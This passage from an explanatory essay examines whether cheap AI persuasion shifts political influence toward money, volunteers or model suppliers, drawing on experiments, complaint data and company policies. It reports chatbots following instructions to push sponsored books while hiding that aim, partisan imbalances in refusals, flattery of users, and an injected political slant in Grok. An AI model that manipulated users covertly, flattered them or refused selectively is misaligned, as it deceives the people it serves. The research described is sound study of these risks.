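| Threat to one's freedom | +0.87 | +0.79 | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Positive impact | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | +0.42 | +0.56 | +0.38 | +0.50 |
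| Negative view of the organisation | +0.38 | +0.40 | +0.55 | +0.48 |
| Willingness to take part | −0.18 (not significant) | −0.23 | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |

People disliked both attempts to persuade them and the use of AI. Attempts to persuade felt much more like a threat to their freedom, while AI did more damage to the organisation's reputation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected each to make the other's effect worse, but did not find this. In the United Kingdom, AI did less damage on some measures when the campaign was trying to persuade. A charity that uses a chatbot to explain how to register to vote may therefore lose more goodwill than a party that uses one to attack its opponents.

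The last row weakens the sceptics' case. People who expected a chatbot were just as willing to talk as people who expected a human. Average willingness was already below the midpoint in both countries, so it may have had little room to fall. Still, on this evidence, AI doesn't make it harder to start a conversation. The participants were also judging a description, and nobody checked whether they would avoid the next campaign that contacted them.

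Knowing that a message comes from an AI does not seem to make it less persuasive. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues had a chatbot argue that undocumented immigrants should qualify for lower tuition fees at state colleges. It introduced itself as an AI to some participants and as a human to others. The conversations raised support for immigrants' access to college benefits by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the effect differed by 0.00 points between the two groups. After five weeks the difference was 0.02 points, well within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues cite other studies with similar results, including Gallegos and others (2025), *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*.

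These findings are compatible because they concern different judgements. A person can resent being contacted by a machine and still think it made a good point about tuition fees. The resentment is directed at the organisation and at later contact, which researchers don't capture when they measure opinions on the issue. The settings also differed, since Jungherr and Rauchfleisch described a campaign from the opposing side, whereas Chen and colleagues' participants met the chatbot in a paid academic survey, with no campaign to resent.

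If that is right, distrust of AI does less to weaken each message than to damage the sender's reputation later. This undermines one hope for volunteers, that listeners would give automated messages less weight. It also means that distrust restrains some buyers more than others. A well-known charity has a reputation to protect, while a front group set up in September to close in November can accept the damage. Any organisation that fears the damage also has a reason to hide its use of AI. Distrust probably matters more when the audience is looking for evidence of public feeling, as when officials give less weight to comments they suspect a machine wrote.

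### Close contests and people who already use chatbots

Spending on persuasion could still matter even if its effects are as small as the sceptics estimate. In *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), Yale's announcement of the advertising study, Coppock said the effects "could make the difference between winning and losing a close election". George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. At a rate of one persuaded voter in 800, a campaign that contacted half a million people would gain about 625 votes.

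But one in 800 is a guess, the data are also consistent with no effect, and the other side will be contacting voters too. A buyer also can't know in advance which election will be that close, and has to spend on many to be sure of affecting one. Small effects therefore give parties a reason to keep spending, but they don't make elections easy to buy.

A stronger reply disputes the sceptical argument's assumption that a persuader must interrupt people who would rather be doing something else. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and that these exchanges can shift their views. These people come with a question, so the persuader doesn't have to buy their attention. They may also trust the chatbot more than they would trust a campaign, because they have used it for everyday tasks such as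 recipes and tax forms.

This removes the first obstacle only for someone who can influence what the chatbot tells people. An outside group can't buy access to those conversations the way it buys a television slot, unless the chatbot's operator sells it or the group manages to plant material that the chatbot will repeat. For everyone else, the figure of 73 people out of 8,253 is still the better guide.

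## The view that cheap persuasion helps those with little money

Someone with a mistake on their credit report needs to convince only one company, rather than reach eight thousand strangers. If they complain through the federal regulator, the company nearly always replies. The main obstacle for such people is putting their case well.

Good advocacy used to be expensive, so the people who went without it were mostly those who couldn't pay. On the hopeful view of AI persuasion, they gain the most if the price falls. A company that already employs forty lobbyists gains a little, while a tenants' group, a patient disputing a bill or an outsider candidate gets good advocacy for the first time. Some small campaigns already text voters with AI. Hackenburg and colleagues also worry about consolidation, but they accept that cheap and widely available persuasion could "help small charities and grassroots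 activists compete against more established and better-funded rivals".

One of their experiments suggests how much a small charity might gain. It tested whether AI or professional canvassers, paid £140 an hour, could persuade people to give more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person and the AI about 21 pence more. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. A village hospice could never have hired those canvassers, but it could probably afford the AI. Save the Children could afford it too, so the hospice would be better equipped than before without necessarily narrowing the gap with its larger rival.

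### Complaints to a financial regulator

The best evidence that AI helps people with few resources comes from complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American agency that passes them on to banks, lenders and credit reporting companies. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, ran 1.13 million complaints from 2015 to 2024 through a program that detects AI writing. The program flagged almost none from before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but 9.8 per cent by March 2024. After ChatGPT's release, companies granted relief in 49.3 per cent of the flagged complaints and in 39.9 per cent of those that looked human. Relief is usually a correction of some kind and seldom a payment.

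People who use ChatGPT might have better cases, so Shin and colleagues used differences between neighbourhoods to isolate the effect of AI, which they put at 6.9 percentage points. AI use was higher where more homes had internet access and where more residents spoke a language other than English at home. The estimate rests on the strong assumption that neither feature affects a company's decision in any other way, though neither predicted relief before ChatGPT existed. The analysis also suggested that the people who turned to AI would otherwise have been slightly less likely to win, so Shin and colleagues call AI an equaliser.

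In one experiment, ChatGPT rewrote real complaints without changing the facts. People who had worked in finance said they were more likely to offer compensation for the rewritten versions, by 0.32 points on a seven-point scale. In another experiment that kept the length the same, the difference was 0.17 points. Companies therefore seem to reward polish as well as merit, which is good for people who use AI and may be bad for those who write their own complaints.

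The use of AI is not limited to the well educated. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated that about 18 per cent of the text of such complaints in 2024 was written with AI assistance, and slightly more in areas where fewer residents had degrees. Use was much lower outside the most urban areas, at 10.9 per cent against 18.2. They also found that companies used AI in up to 24 per cent of the text of their press releases.

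The number of complaints has since quadrupled, from 1.66 million in 2023 to 3.19 million in 2024 and 6.64 million in 2025, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). Complaints had already nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so the recent rise may not mean that AI has given millions of ordinary people a voice. The CFPB also blames credit repair firms, which charge people for help with their credit records, and influencers who give credit advice on social media. Some of the increase is therefore paid advocacy, although the people paying for it are unlikely to be rich.

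The agency thinks AI tools "empower bad actors" to flood it with duplicate and spurious complaints, but its evidence of how often this happens is weak. Companies returned about 470,000 complaints in 2025, roughly 8 per cent of those they received, because they suspected fraud. A single credit reporting company made more than 90 per cent of these returns, and it may just be quicker than others to suspect fraud.

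The CFPB now tells people to dispute errors with the credit reporting company before complaining to the agency, and it plans stricter identity checks. Goodwin's *The Bureau Moves to Clean Up a Complaint System* (2026) notes that the agency developed its reforms with Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, among other companies. About 5.1 million of the 2025 complaints were about those three. In American Banker's *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*, Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center said the agency seemed to be trying to deter people from complaining. National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* reports fears that the new requirements will mostly discourage older people and low-income families with genuine complaints.

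Relief may also be getting harder to obtain. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Broken CFPB Has Abandoned the United States* finds that between two seven-month periods a year apart, complaints from Alabama rose by 106 per cent while the share that won relief fell from 49 to 35 per cent. The group blames the CFPB's new leadership. By these figures, the number of complaints that won relief still rose by nearly half.

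Other public bodies have had similar surges. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) documents 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions in which officials or other credible sources linked a rise in the number or complexity of requests to AI. Most involved ordinary people acting in good faith. Some German social courts attributed a 55 per cent rise in cases in 2025 largely to AI, but Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that claimants had become more likely to win. In 14 of the 84 cases, governments responded by making it harder to apply, and Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. Such measures deter poorer people most, and a fee would make access depend on money where it used to depend on skill.

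All these people were pursuing their own cases with an official or a company. Public opinion is a harder test for the hopeful view, because the poorer side usually faces a richer one using the same tools to address the same audience.

### Budgets of four to one

Economists often describe such contests with a formula named after Gordon Tullock. If one side spends x and the other y, the first side's share of the influence is xʳ / (xʳ + yʳ). The exponent r measures how decisive spending is. At r = 1, each side's share of the influence equals its share of the money. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025), which uses the formula for the probability of winning a fight, calls contests with r above 1 "rich-rewarding" and those with r below 1 "poor-rewarding". If one side spends four times as much as the other, it gets 67 per cent of the influence at r = 0.5, 80 per cent at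 r = 1 and 94 per cent at r = 2.

A price cut for both sides changes none of these figures. If messages cost a tenth as much, each side sends ten times as many, and the ratio between them stays the same. A fall in price is therefore not enough to support the view that cheap persuasion helps those with little money.

One argument for this view concerns the cost of entry. Before a campaign can reach anybody, someone has to research the question, draft the case and learn the procedure, which costs a small group about as much as a large one. Suppose one side has a budget of 4 and the other has 1, both must first pay the same entry cost, and only what remains buys influence. The table gives the poorer side's share of the influence.

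| r | Entry cost 0.8 | Entry cost 0.2 | No entry cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 31% | 33% |
| 1 | 6% | 17% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 4% | 6% |

At r = 1, cutting the entry cost from 0.8 to 0.2 nearly triples the poorer side's share. The poorer side gains even more if the cost starts at 1 or higher, because it then has no influence at all before the cut. But at r = 1 no cut can lift its share of influence above 20 per cent, which is its share of the money. Cheap advocacy can bring a poor group into the contest, but the richer side still has four times the budget for everything else.

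The poorer side can also lose if AI makes spending more decisive. If the entry cost falls from 0.8 to 0.2 while r, the decisiveness of spending, rises from 1 to 2, the poorer side's share drops from 6 to 4 per cent. It gains only if r stays below about 1.8.

AI clearly cuts the price for both sides, and the complaints suggest that it also lowers the cost of entry, since people who struggle with formal English can now send a professional letter. Its effect on r is much harder to judge. One reason to expect a low r is that extra argument brings diminishing returns. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed their AI to human speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and moved opinion by about 4 points less. Across their experiments, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. If that pattern continued, gaining another 4 points would take around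 110 claims per conversation, and few people would stay that long.

But money also buys more conversations and better models. Schmitz and colleagues point out that the most capable AI agents are paid services. If the best model reliably beat the second best in front of the same audience, a modest difference in spending could decide the contest, and r would be high. Elections raise r further because a candidate with a slim majority wins the whole office. The hopeful view is therefore most plausible for contests over opinion where cheap models are nearly as good as expensive ones.

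### Whether rival campaigns cancel out

If both sides send ten times as many messages and their efforts cancel out, they have still spent the money. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives a formula for how much equal rivals spend in such a contest when they are free to choose the amount. With N rivals and r no higher than 1, their combined spending is r(N − 1)/N of the prize's value. Two rivals together spend half the prize's value at r = 1 and a quarter at r = 0.5. Ten rivals together spend nine tenths at r = 1.

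The price of a message does not appear in the formula, so when persuasion gets cheaper, the rivals send more messages and spend as much as before. A higher r increases the waste. Extending the formula to three rivals at r = 2 gives total spending a third higher than the value of the prize. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) notes that Tullock's own tables include cases like this. They can't last, because a rival would do better by not competing.

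Actual political spending in the United States is far less than half the value of the policies at stake, so the formula is a poor guide to amounts. It is more useful for showing that the volume of messages grows as their price falls, which burdens the people who receive them. mySociety, which runs British websites for requesting public information and reporting potholes, discusses planning disputes in *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026). One person's success in these disputes is another's failure, and mySociety argues that when both sides can produce submissions more cheaply, everyone's costs go up and nobody benefits. A published freedom of information request is different, because the next person who wants the document can read it. Many complaints about credit reports are also different, because nobody was entitled to benefit from the error being corrected.

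Opposing campaigns that cancel each other out may still leave people better informed, since AI seems to persuade largely by supplying information. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility, but the people in their experiments could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. People who heard both sides might therefore keep their original opinions and pick up false figures from each.

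Even so, a poor group may reasonably prefer a wasteful contest to no contest. If the group was absent before, its opponent had the audience to itself, and the group has to accept the waste in order to be heard.

### People without a paid advocate

Campaigns can cancel out only if both sides run one. In Tullock's formula, a side that spends nothing gets nothing, however low r is. The economist Mancur Olson explained in the 1960s why large groups often spend nothing. If consumers had paid for all of the sugar subsidies, worth $5 billion over five years, each American would have paid less than $4 a year. Few people would give up an evening to save that much, but the producers had a strong reason to organise.

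AI may change this a little, because it can tell people where to complain and help one irritated consumer produce the kind of brief that once took a staffed organisation. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026) reports that complaints to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's own administration, rose by 54 per cent in 2025 to 3,490. The office thinks this was partly because AI tools suggested it to people looking for help. Inquiries rose by only 19 per cent, so many of the new complainants may have gained little. A child in care or a prisoner without internet access still gains nothing from a cheaper letter unless someone else decides to write it.

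That other person is often a volunteer, and AI multiplies volunteers' work as well as money's. If it multiplied both equally, the volunteer group in the earlier example would keep its half of the influence, but how much AI multiplies volunteers' work depends on what they do. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 elite competitive debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. The debaters became only 1 point more persuasive, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. They had been writing about 54 words every minute and a half, while the AI produced 294 almost at once. Volunteers who keep talking to people in their own words are therefore unlikely to gain much from AI.

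Volunteers could let the AI write the messages and send them under their own names. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only strangers, and they note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. A richer rival would find that advantage hard to buy. But a volunteer with thirty friends in the district could already write to all of them in an evening, and AI doesn't give the volunteer more friends to write to. AI helps far more with research and drafting, which is most of what a residents' association needs when it objects to a planning application.

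## The view that power passes to the owners of models and platforms

On this view, the real power lies with the companies that build and control AI systems. Hackenburg and colleagues call these companies suppliers, a term that here also covers the owners of platforms. Suppliers could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for, and their influence would grow "even when access among users is perfectly equal". For example, a residents' association and the property developer it opposes may well use the same chatbot to draft their submissions, and neither gains an advantage from it unless the supplier gives one of them better help.

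A supplier can refuse to work for a campaign, which limits what money can buy. The supplier also decides how its chatbot answers people who have never heard from a campaign.

Newspaper owners have long had similar powers, since they can reject advertisements and set the editorial line. But readers can compare different papers' front pages, whereas a chatbot writes a separate answer for each person in private. Very rich people can also buy a company that runs a model or platform, as Elon Musk did when he paid $44 billion for Twitter in 2022. So influence would still be for sale, but buyers would have to pay for a whole company rather than a monthly subscription.

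### What a supplier's favour is worth

Tullock's contest formula gives an idea of how much a supplier could shift influence between two sides. Suppose one side spends four times as much as the other, and the supplier makes each of the poorer side's dollars q times as effective. The poorer side's share of the influence is then qʳ / (qʳ + 4ʳ), where r measures how decisive spending is. If q is 4, the poorer side gets half the influence whatever the value of r, because the supplier has in effect quadrupled that side's budget.

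A refusal is worse than poor service if the customer has no other supplier, because a side that can make no effort gets no influence. If the customer can switch to another model, the damage depends on how good that model is. If both sides have the same budget but one has to use a model that is only f times as effective, that side's share of influence is fʳ / (1 + fʳ). At r = 1, its share is 47 per cent if f is 0.9 and 33 per cent if f is 0.5. At r = 2, the figures are 45 and 20 per cent. A supplier's power over campaigns therefore depends on how much better its model is than the best one a refused customer can still get.

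### What OpenAI and Anthropic let campaigns do

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibits anyone from using the company's products for political campaigning or lobbying. OpenAI defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. Campaign staff may use ChatGPT to summarise polls, plan events or draft a speech that a person will give, but not to write campaign texts, choose which voters get which message, or run a chatbot that talks to the public. A texting bot like those Akillion sells would break these rules if it ran on OpenAI's models, even if a person checked every message.

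OpenAI says it wants to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. But its rules on campaigning are hard to enforce, because it allows a paragraph as a candidate's talking points and forbids the same paragraph as a mass text message. Its definition of campaigning also leaves out much cultural influence. A food company trying to make people comfortable with a new additive isn't supporting a candidate, a party or a ballot measure, and an appeal to shoppers may not count as lobbying either.

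Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has become more permissive about political uses. In 2024 it prohibited all campaigning and lobbying (Anthropic, *U.S. elections readiness*, 2024). By April 2026 it regarded creating campaign content as legitimate and tested whether Claude would help with it (Anthropic, *An update on our election safeguards*, 2026). Nine days after the November 2026 midterm elections, it dropped a blanket ban on using personal data to target voters (Rijo, *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, 2026). Anthropic still forbids deception, such as fake accounts, hidden senders and false information about how to vote. A campaign that OpenAI turns away may therefore be able to use Claude if it is open about who it is.

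Anthropic has also given itself more discretion. It used to reserve the right to suspend customers when it learned of a violation, and Rijo notes that it can now act when it suspects one. A mistaken suspension in the last week of October could seriously harm a campaign, even if Anthropic reversed it in November. But its rules don't stop everyone. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) acknowledges that propaganda offices and commercial firms used Claude to run fake accounts and news sites, which the rules already prohibited.

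Other suppliers have set different limits. Meta barred political advertisers from using its AI ad-making tools in 2023, and Google began to restrict which election questions its Gemini chatbot would answer in 2024.

A supplier that bans AI campaigning for everyone still helps some groups more than others. In the earlier contest between a group with volunteers and a group with money, the volunteers lost ground because AI let the other group buy more effort with its money. A ban would restore the volunteers' position, but it would take away the only advocate that a small group with neither money nor volunteers can afford.

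### Models that anyone can download

A company can enforce its rules only on people who rely on its services. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. The developer can attach conditions to the licence, but it can't see what people do with their copies or cut them off. Users can also retrain the model to argue for positions it originally avoided.

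How much this weakens the large suppliers depends on how persuasive the open models are. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested five models as shopping assistants, including the open-weight models DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b. They found no significant differences in how well the models sold products. But only about 80 people used each model in each version of the experiment, so the study could easily have missed a real gap of 15 percentage points. If the gap between open and commercial models is small, a campaign that loses access to a commercial model can switch to an open one and be almost as persuasive.

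A campaign with its own model still has to reach people, usually through a phone network or a social media site. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these channels check who is sending, and they expect the checks to become stricter. Open-weight models may therefore shift power from companies that own models to companies that own platforms. (The platforms' rules are not watertight either, since Doublespeed sells thousands of accounts that break them.)

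Open-weight models also don't reduce a supplier's power over its own chatbot. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a ballot measure gets an answer from OpenAI's model, no matter how many other models a campaign could download.

### What chatbots tell people when nobody asks them to persuade

In a sample from one week before the 2026 midterms, 5.75 per cent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). Only about one in 10,000 asked whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the political share rose to about 10 per cent on election day, and that most people wanted information. They were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote when the contest was a judicial race or ballot measure. Voters in those contests often have no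 party label to go by, so a slant in the chatbot's answers would probably matter most there.

Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, tested whether chatbots influence voters without being told to. They first asked 18 models to choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, a hundred times each, and 16 chose Biden every time. On average, the models refused 36 per cent of questions about the negative effects of Biden's policies and 17 per cent of those about Trump's.

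Three of the models then discussed the candidates' policies with registered voters over five exchanges. Each voter divided 100 points between the two candidates before and after the discussion. Biden's lead in the implied vote grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. About a quarter of the voters who had been neutral came to favour Biden, and nearly a fifth of Trump's supporters became less committed, while Biden's supporters hardly changed.

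These models are long out of date, and answering a survey just after a conversation is not the same as voting. Potter and colleagues found that neutral voters moved further when the model's answers favoured Biden more strongly, but this correlation does not establish that the slant caused the shift.

The slant seems to come partly from how companies prepare models for the public. The model Mixtral chose Trump 53 times out of 100 before its developer trained it to follow instructions, and never afterwards. Potter and colleagues don't know which part of that training was responsible, and the developer may not have intended the result. A company can influence its users' politics by accident, and could do so deliberately if it learned how this happens.

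A later experiment found an effect of similar size on policy questions. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025) report that voters who discussed an issue with a model moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position, at least as much as professional campaign advertising moves people. They also examined 43 models and found that those with moderate overall positions usually held strongly partisan positions on particular topics, which averaged out.

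This makes it harder to check whether a chatbot is neutral. In April 2026, Anthropic scored two of its models at 95 and 96 per cent for even-handedness, based partly on whether they answered opposing sides at similar length and with similar care. A model could score well overall on such a test and still strongly favour one side on a few subjects.

A slanted chatbot's influence has limits. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) tested chatbots that framed policy questions around particular values. It reports that people with less rigid political commitments may be more open to such framing, while people whose values clashed with the chatbot's tended to move the other way. A supplier that slanted its answers might therefore win over some users and harden others against its position.

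### A bookshop with paid recommendations

A supplier could also sell its influence to a sponsor. Salvi and colleagues tested how much a sponsor might gain in an experiment with 2,012 regular e-book readers. Each reader chose a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. A random fifth of the titles on offer counted as sponsored. Some readers used a search page that listed sponsored books first. Others talked to a chatbot that either showed a sponsored book first or had instructions to persuade the reader to choose one.

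The detection score in the table is the share of the books a reader named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across readers. Readers who noticed no promotion scored zero.

| Version | Readers who chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
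| Chatbot persuades, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot persuades and hides its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting a sponsored book first on the list did little to raise the share of readers who chose one above the 20 per cent expected from random choice. Persuasion by the chatbots had a large effect, and labels reduced it by an amount that could be due to chance. The chatbots praised the sponsored books, but their success was more closely associated with describing the other books flatly or hedging them with warnings.

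Readers could exchange their book for a dollar. Those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else, and the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored.

The choice of a novel matters little, and many people are happy to leave it to someone else. They may resist more when the subject is immigration or tax, and disclosure may also work better there. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used 60 British policy questions on which AI had proved especially persuasive, and found that telling people the chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive. Salvi and colleagues suspect that their readers noticed the "Sponsored" label on a book without realising that the advice around it was a sales pitch.

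Salvi and colleagues wrote the instructions for five models they didn't own, and the models followed them, even when told to hide what they were doing. So much of the supplier's power belongs to whoever writes the instructions. A shop or news site that builds an assistant on another company's model can also slant its advice, unless the model's developer forbids this and notices it.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

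OpenAI already sells advertising in ChatGPT, but not the kind that worked so well in the bookshop. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) require advertisements to be easy to tell apart from the chatbot, so buyers get something closer to advertising space than to a recommendation.

OpenAI rejects advertisements about candidates, elections, public policy and contested social issues, as well as all advertising by governments. It also keeps other companies' advertisements out of conversations that involve political advocacy. In this one market, a private company has stopped political groups from buying influence, however large their budgets.

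The company could reverse that decision. OpenAI describes political advertising as "currently disallowed" and expects to open ChatGPT to more kinds of advertiser over time, though it doesn't mention political advertisers. Models are expensive to run, and Salvi and colleagues recall that companies now experimenting with sponsored content once described advertising in chatbots as a "last resort".

The ban also covers politics more thoroughly than culture. In the United States, approved health companies may advertise to raise awareness of a disease, as long as they don't advocate a policy. These campaigns can change what people regard as an illness and whether they think it needs treatment.

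### Writing web pages for chatbots to find

A sponsor that can't buy a chatbot's answer can try to change the material the answer is based on. Chatbots search the web for recent events that their training doesn't cover. In Anthropic's tests, two models searched the web for 92 and 95 per cent of questions about the midterms, so their answers depended partly on what they found online. A group with money could astroturf by setting up dozens of seemingly independent sites that repeat the same claim and are meant to be read first by chatbots.

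Anthropic's new policy prohibits using Claude to manipulate the sources that search engines and AI systems rely on. The banned methods include fake reviews, fake accounts and networks of sites, according to Rijo. The ban suggests that Anthropic expects people to try these methods, but it is not evidence that they work.

The ban also cannot stop people from building such sites with another model or by hand. To keep those sites out of its chatbot's answers, a supplier has to decide which sources the chatbot should trust. Better protection from rich sponsors therefore gives the supplier itself more control over what counts as a reliable account of a public question.

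### Whether competition and scrutiny restrain suppliers

Suppliers might have less freedom than this implies. If one company turns a campaign away, another may take its money. If a chatbot's slant becomes obvious, users can leave and journalists can report it.

Competition does seem to limit a supplier's power to refuse customers. Anthropic now accepts political work that OpenAI prohibits, and anyone both companies turn away can use an open-weight model. But suppliers that compete for political customers are selling influence to whoever can pay, so to the extent that competition limits their power, it supports the view that AI lets money buy influence more directly.

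Competition has less effect on the answers that ordinary users get. Users who switched chatbots in 2024 would have found much the same slant in almost all of them, and *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) reports that most larger models still lean slightly left. Suppliers also compete by pleasing users. The same paper cites research in which flattering chatbots endorsed users' opinions almost 50 per cent more often than other people did, and users trusted and preferred them. Such flattery is bad for users' judgement, but it also restrains suppliers, because an owner cannot easily spread opinions through a chatbot that agrees with everyone.

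Politicians have started to pay attention. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) describes a March letter in which Senator Mark Warner recommended that technology companies take measures against deceptive election content. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic received the *Joint Letter to AI Companies on Election* (Rep. Lawler's office, 2026). Companies can answer such letters with little effort, so independent testing is probably the stronger check.

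Individual users notice little bias. Even when the chatbot in the bookshop was openly pushing a title, only 22 per cent of readers reported any. Researchers can detect much more because they can ask a chatbot the same questions repeatedly and compare the answers, as Potter and colleagues did. Users can sometimes spot a crude slant, however. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users noticed within hours, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. A subtler change, limited to one issue or to a few undecided voters, would be much harder to detect.

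Suppliers have the clearest motive to slant answers about their own regulation. OpenAI's investors and Anthropic were on opposite sides of the super PAC contests of 2026. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026) adds that Meta was funding groups to shape AI policy in Texas and California, and that Google and Meta were both backing another group. These companies or their investors paid for ordinary campaigning even though several of the companies run chatbots with enormous audiences. Perhaps they thought a slanted chatbot wouldn't work, or that being found out would do too much damage. But tests that compare how a chatbot treats the left and the right could easily miss a slant on AI regulation, because it need not favour either party.

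## How well AI persuades and how long the effect lasts

Persuasive AI is worth renting or owning only if it changes people's minds for long enough to benefit whoever is paying. Early results were modest. Stanford HAI's *AI's Powers of Political Persuasion* (2023) describes an experiment in which GPT-3 wrote short arguments for policies such as a carbon tax. Readers moved a few points on a scale from 0 to 100, about as far as they did after reading arguments by people. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) summarises a later analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025, which also found AI about as persuasive as humans on average.

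Newer experiments let people talk with a model instead of reading its messages. In most of them, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, have the conversation, and rate it again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average rating afterward and that of a group who talked about something else or had no conversation.

An effect of 10 points is an average change in people's ratings, not the percentage of people the AI converted. Everyone may have moved 10 points, so that someone who had rated a policy at 30 now rates it at 40 and still opposes it. Or a fifth of them may have moved 50 points while the rest didn't move at all, which would change far more votes.

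### Training, instructions and size

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a model persuasive. They collected 76,977 responses from British adults, who discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Participants had to stay for only two exchanges to earn their fee, but they averaged seven, or about nine minutes. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points (41 per cent) further than a 200-word message from the same model.

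Larger models were more persuasive, but not by much. A large advantage would tend to give influence to the few organisations that can build or pay for such models. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Among models that companies had already prepared for public use, the relationship between computing power and persuasiveness was too weak to distinguish from chance. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than Hackenburg and Tappin's team would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

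The two versions differed in their post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text. For their own method, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change a person's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies, and the second model picked the most promising. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open models. It raised a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o, but it did much less for commercial models. Models were also more persuasive when told to provide facts and evidence, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when simply told to be persuasive.

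Personalisation made the models only 0.4 points more persuasive on average, and never more than 1 point, even though some of them knew a person's age, gender, party and own explanation of their opinion. Kokotajlo expected large ideologies to benefit from having more data. These results suggest that a file on every voter would add little, and that the useful data would be a record of thousands of past conversations, marked to show which ones persuaded people. Such a record can turn a cheap model into a good persuader, though a small group could still download that model once somebody had trained and published it.

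Commercial models also differ in how well they persuade. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven of them on 19,145 people and two issues, and measured the share of people who supported a policy afterwards. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed that share by 16.7 percentage points and Grok 4 by 10.7. In the contest formula used earlier, with r = 1 and equal budgets, a side that had to use the weaker model would get about 39 per cent of the influence. The public could buy access to both models, so the gap would mostly hurt a campaign that the stronger model's supplier had turned away.

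### Voters in three countries

Changing someone's opinion of a policy is easier than changing their opinion of a presidential candidate. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested candidates, in experiments that *Nature* published in December 2025. The American one took place about two months before the 2024 election and lasted around six minutes per person. By Waldron's account for Cornell University, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026), a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one that argued for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. (Accounts of the smaller figure differ. Polskie Radio's *AI chatbots found to influence voters more than traditional ads* (2025) puts it at 2.3, and Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* has the two chatbots the other way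 round.)

In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved people who favoured the other candidate by about 10 points. These conversations took place within two weeks of the vote, when voters are hardest to move, as Kalla and Broockman's evidence from door-to-door canvassing suggests. Perhaps the effect was smaller in the United States because Americans had firmer opinions about Harris and Trump. The largest shift came from a smaller experiment with about 500 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. That fits older research, which found that persuasion works best when voters have no party label to go by.

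Science News reports that the chatbots changed people's ratings but seldom changed how they planned to vote. It quotes Lisa Argyle, a political scientist who was not involved in the research, as saying that the chatbots changed how warmly people felt about the opposing candidate but not how they saw their own.

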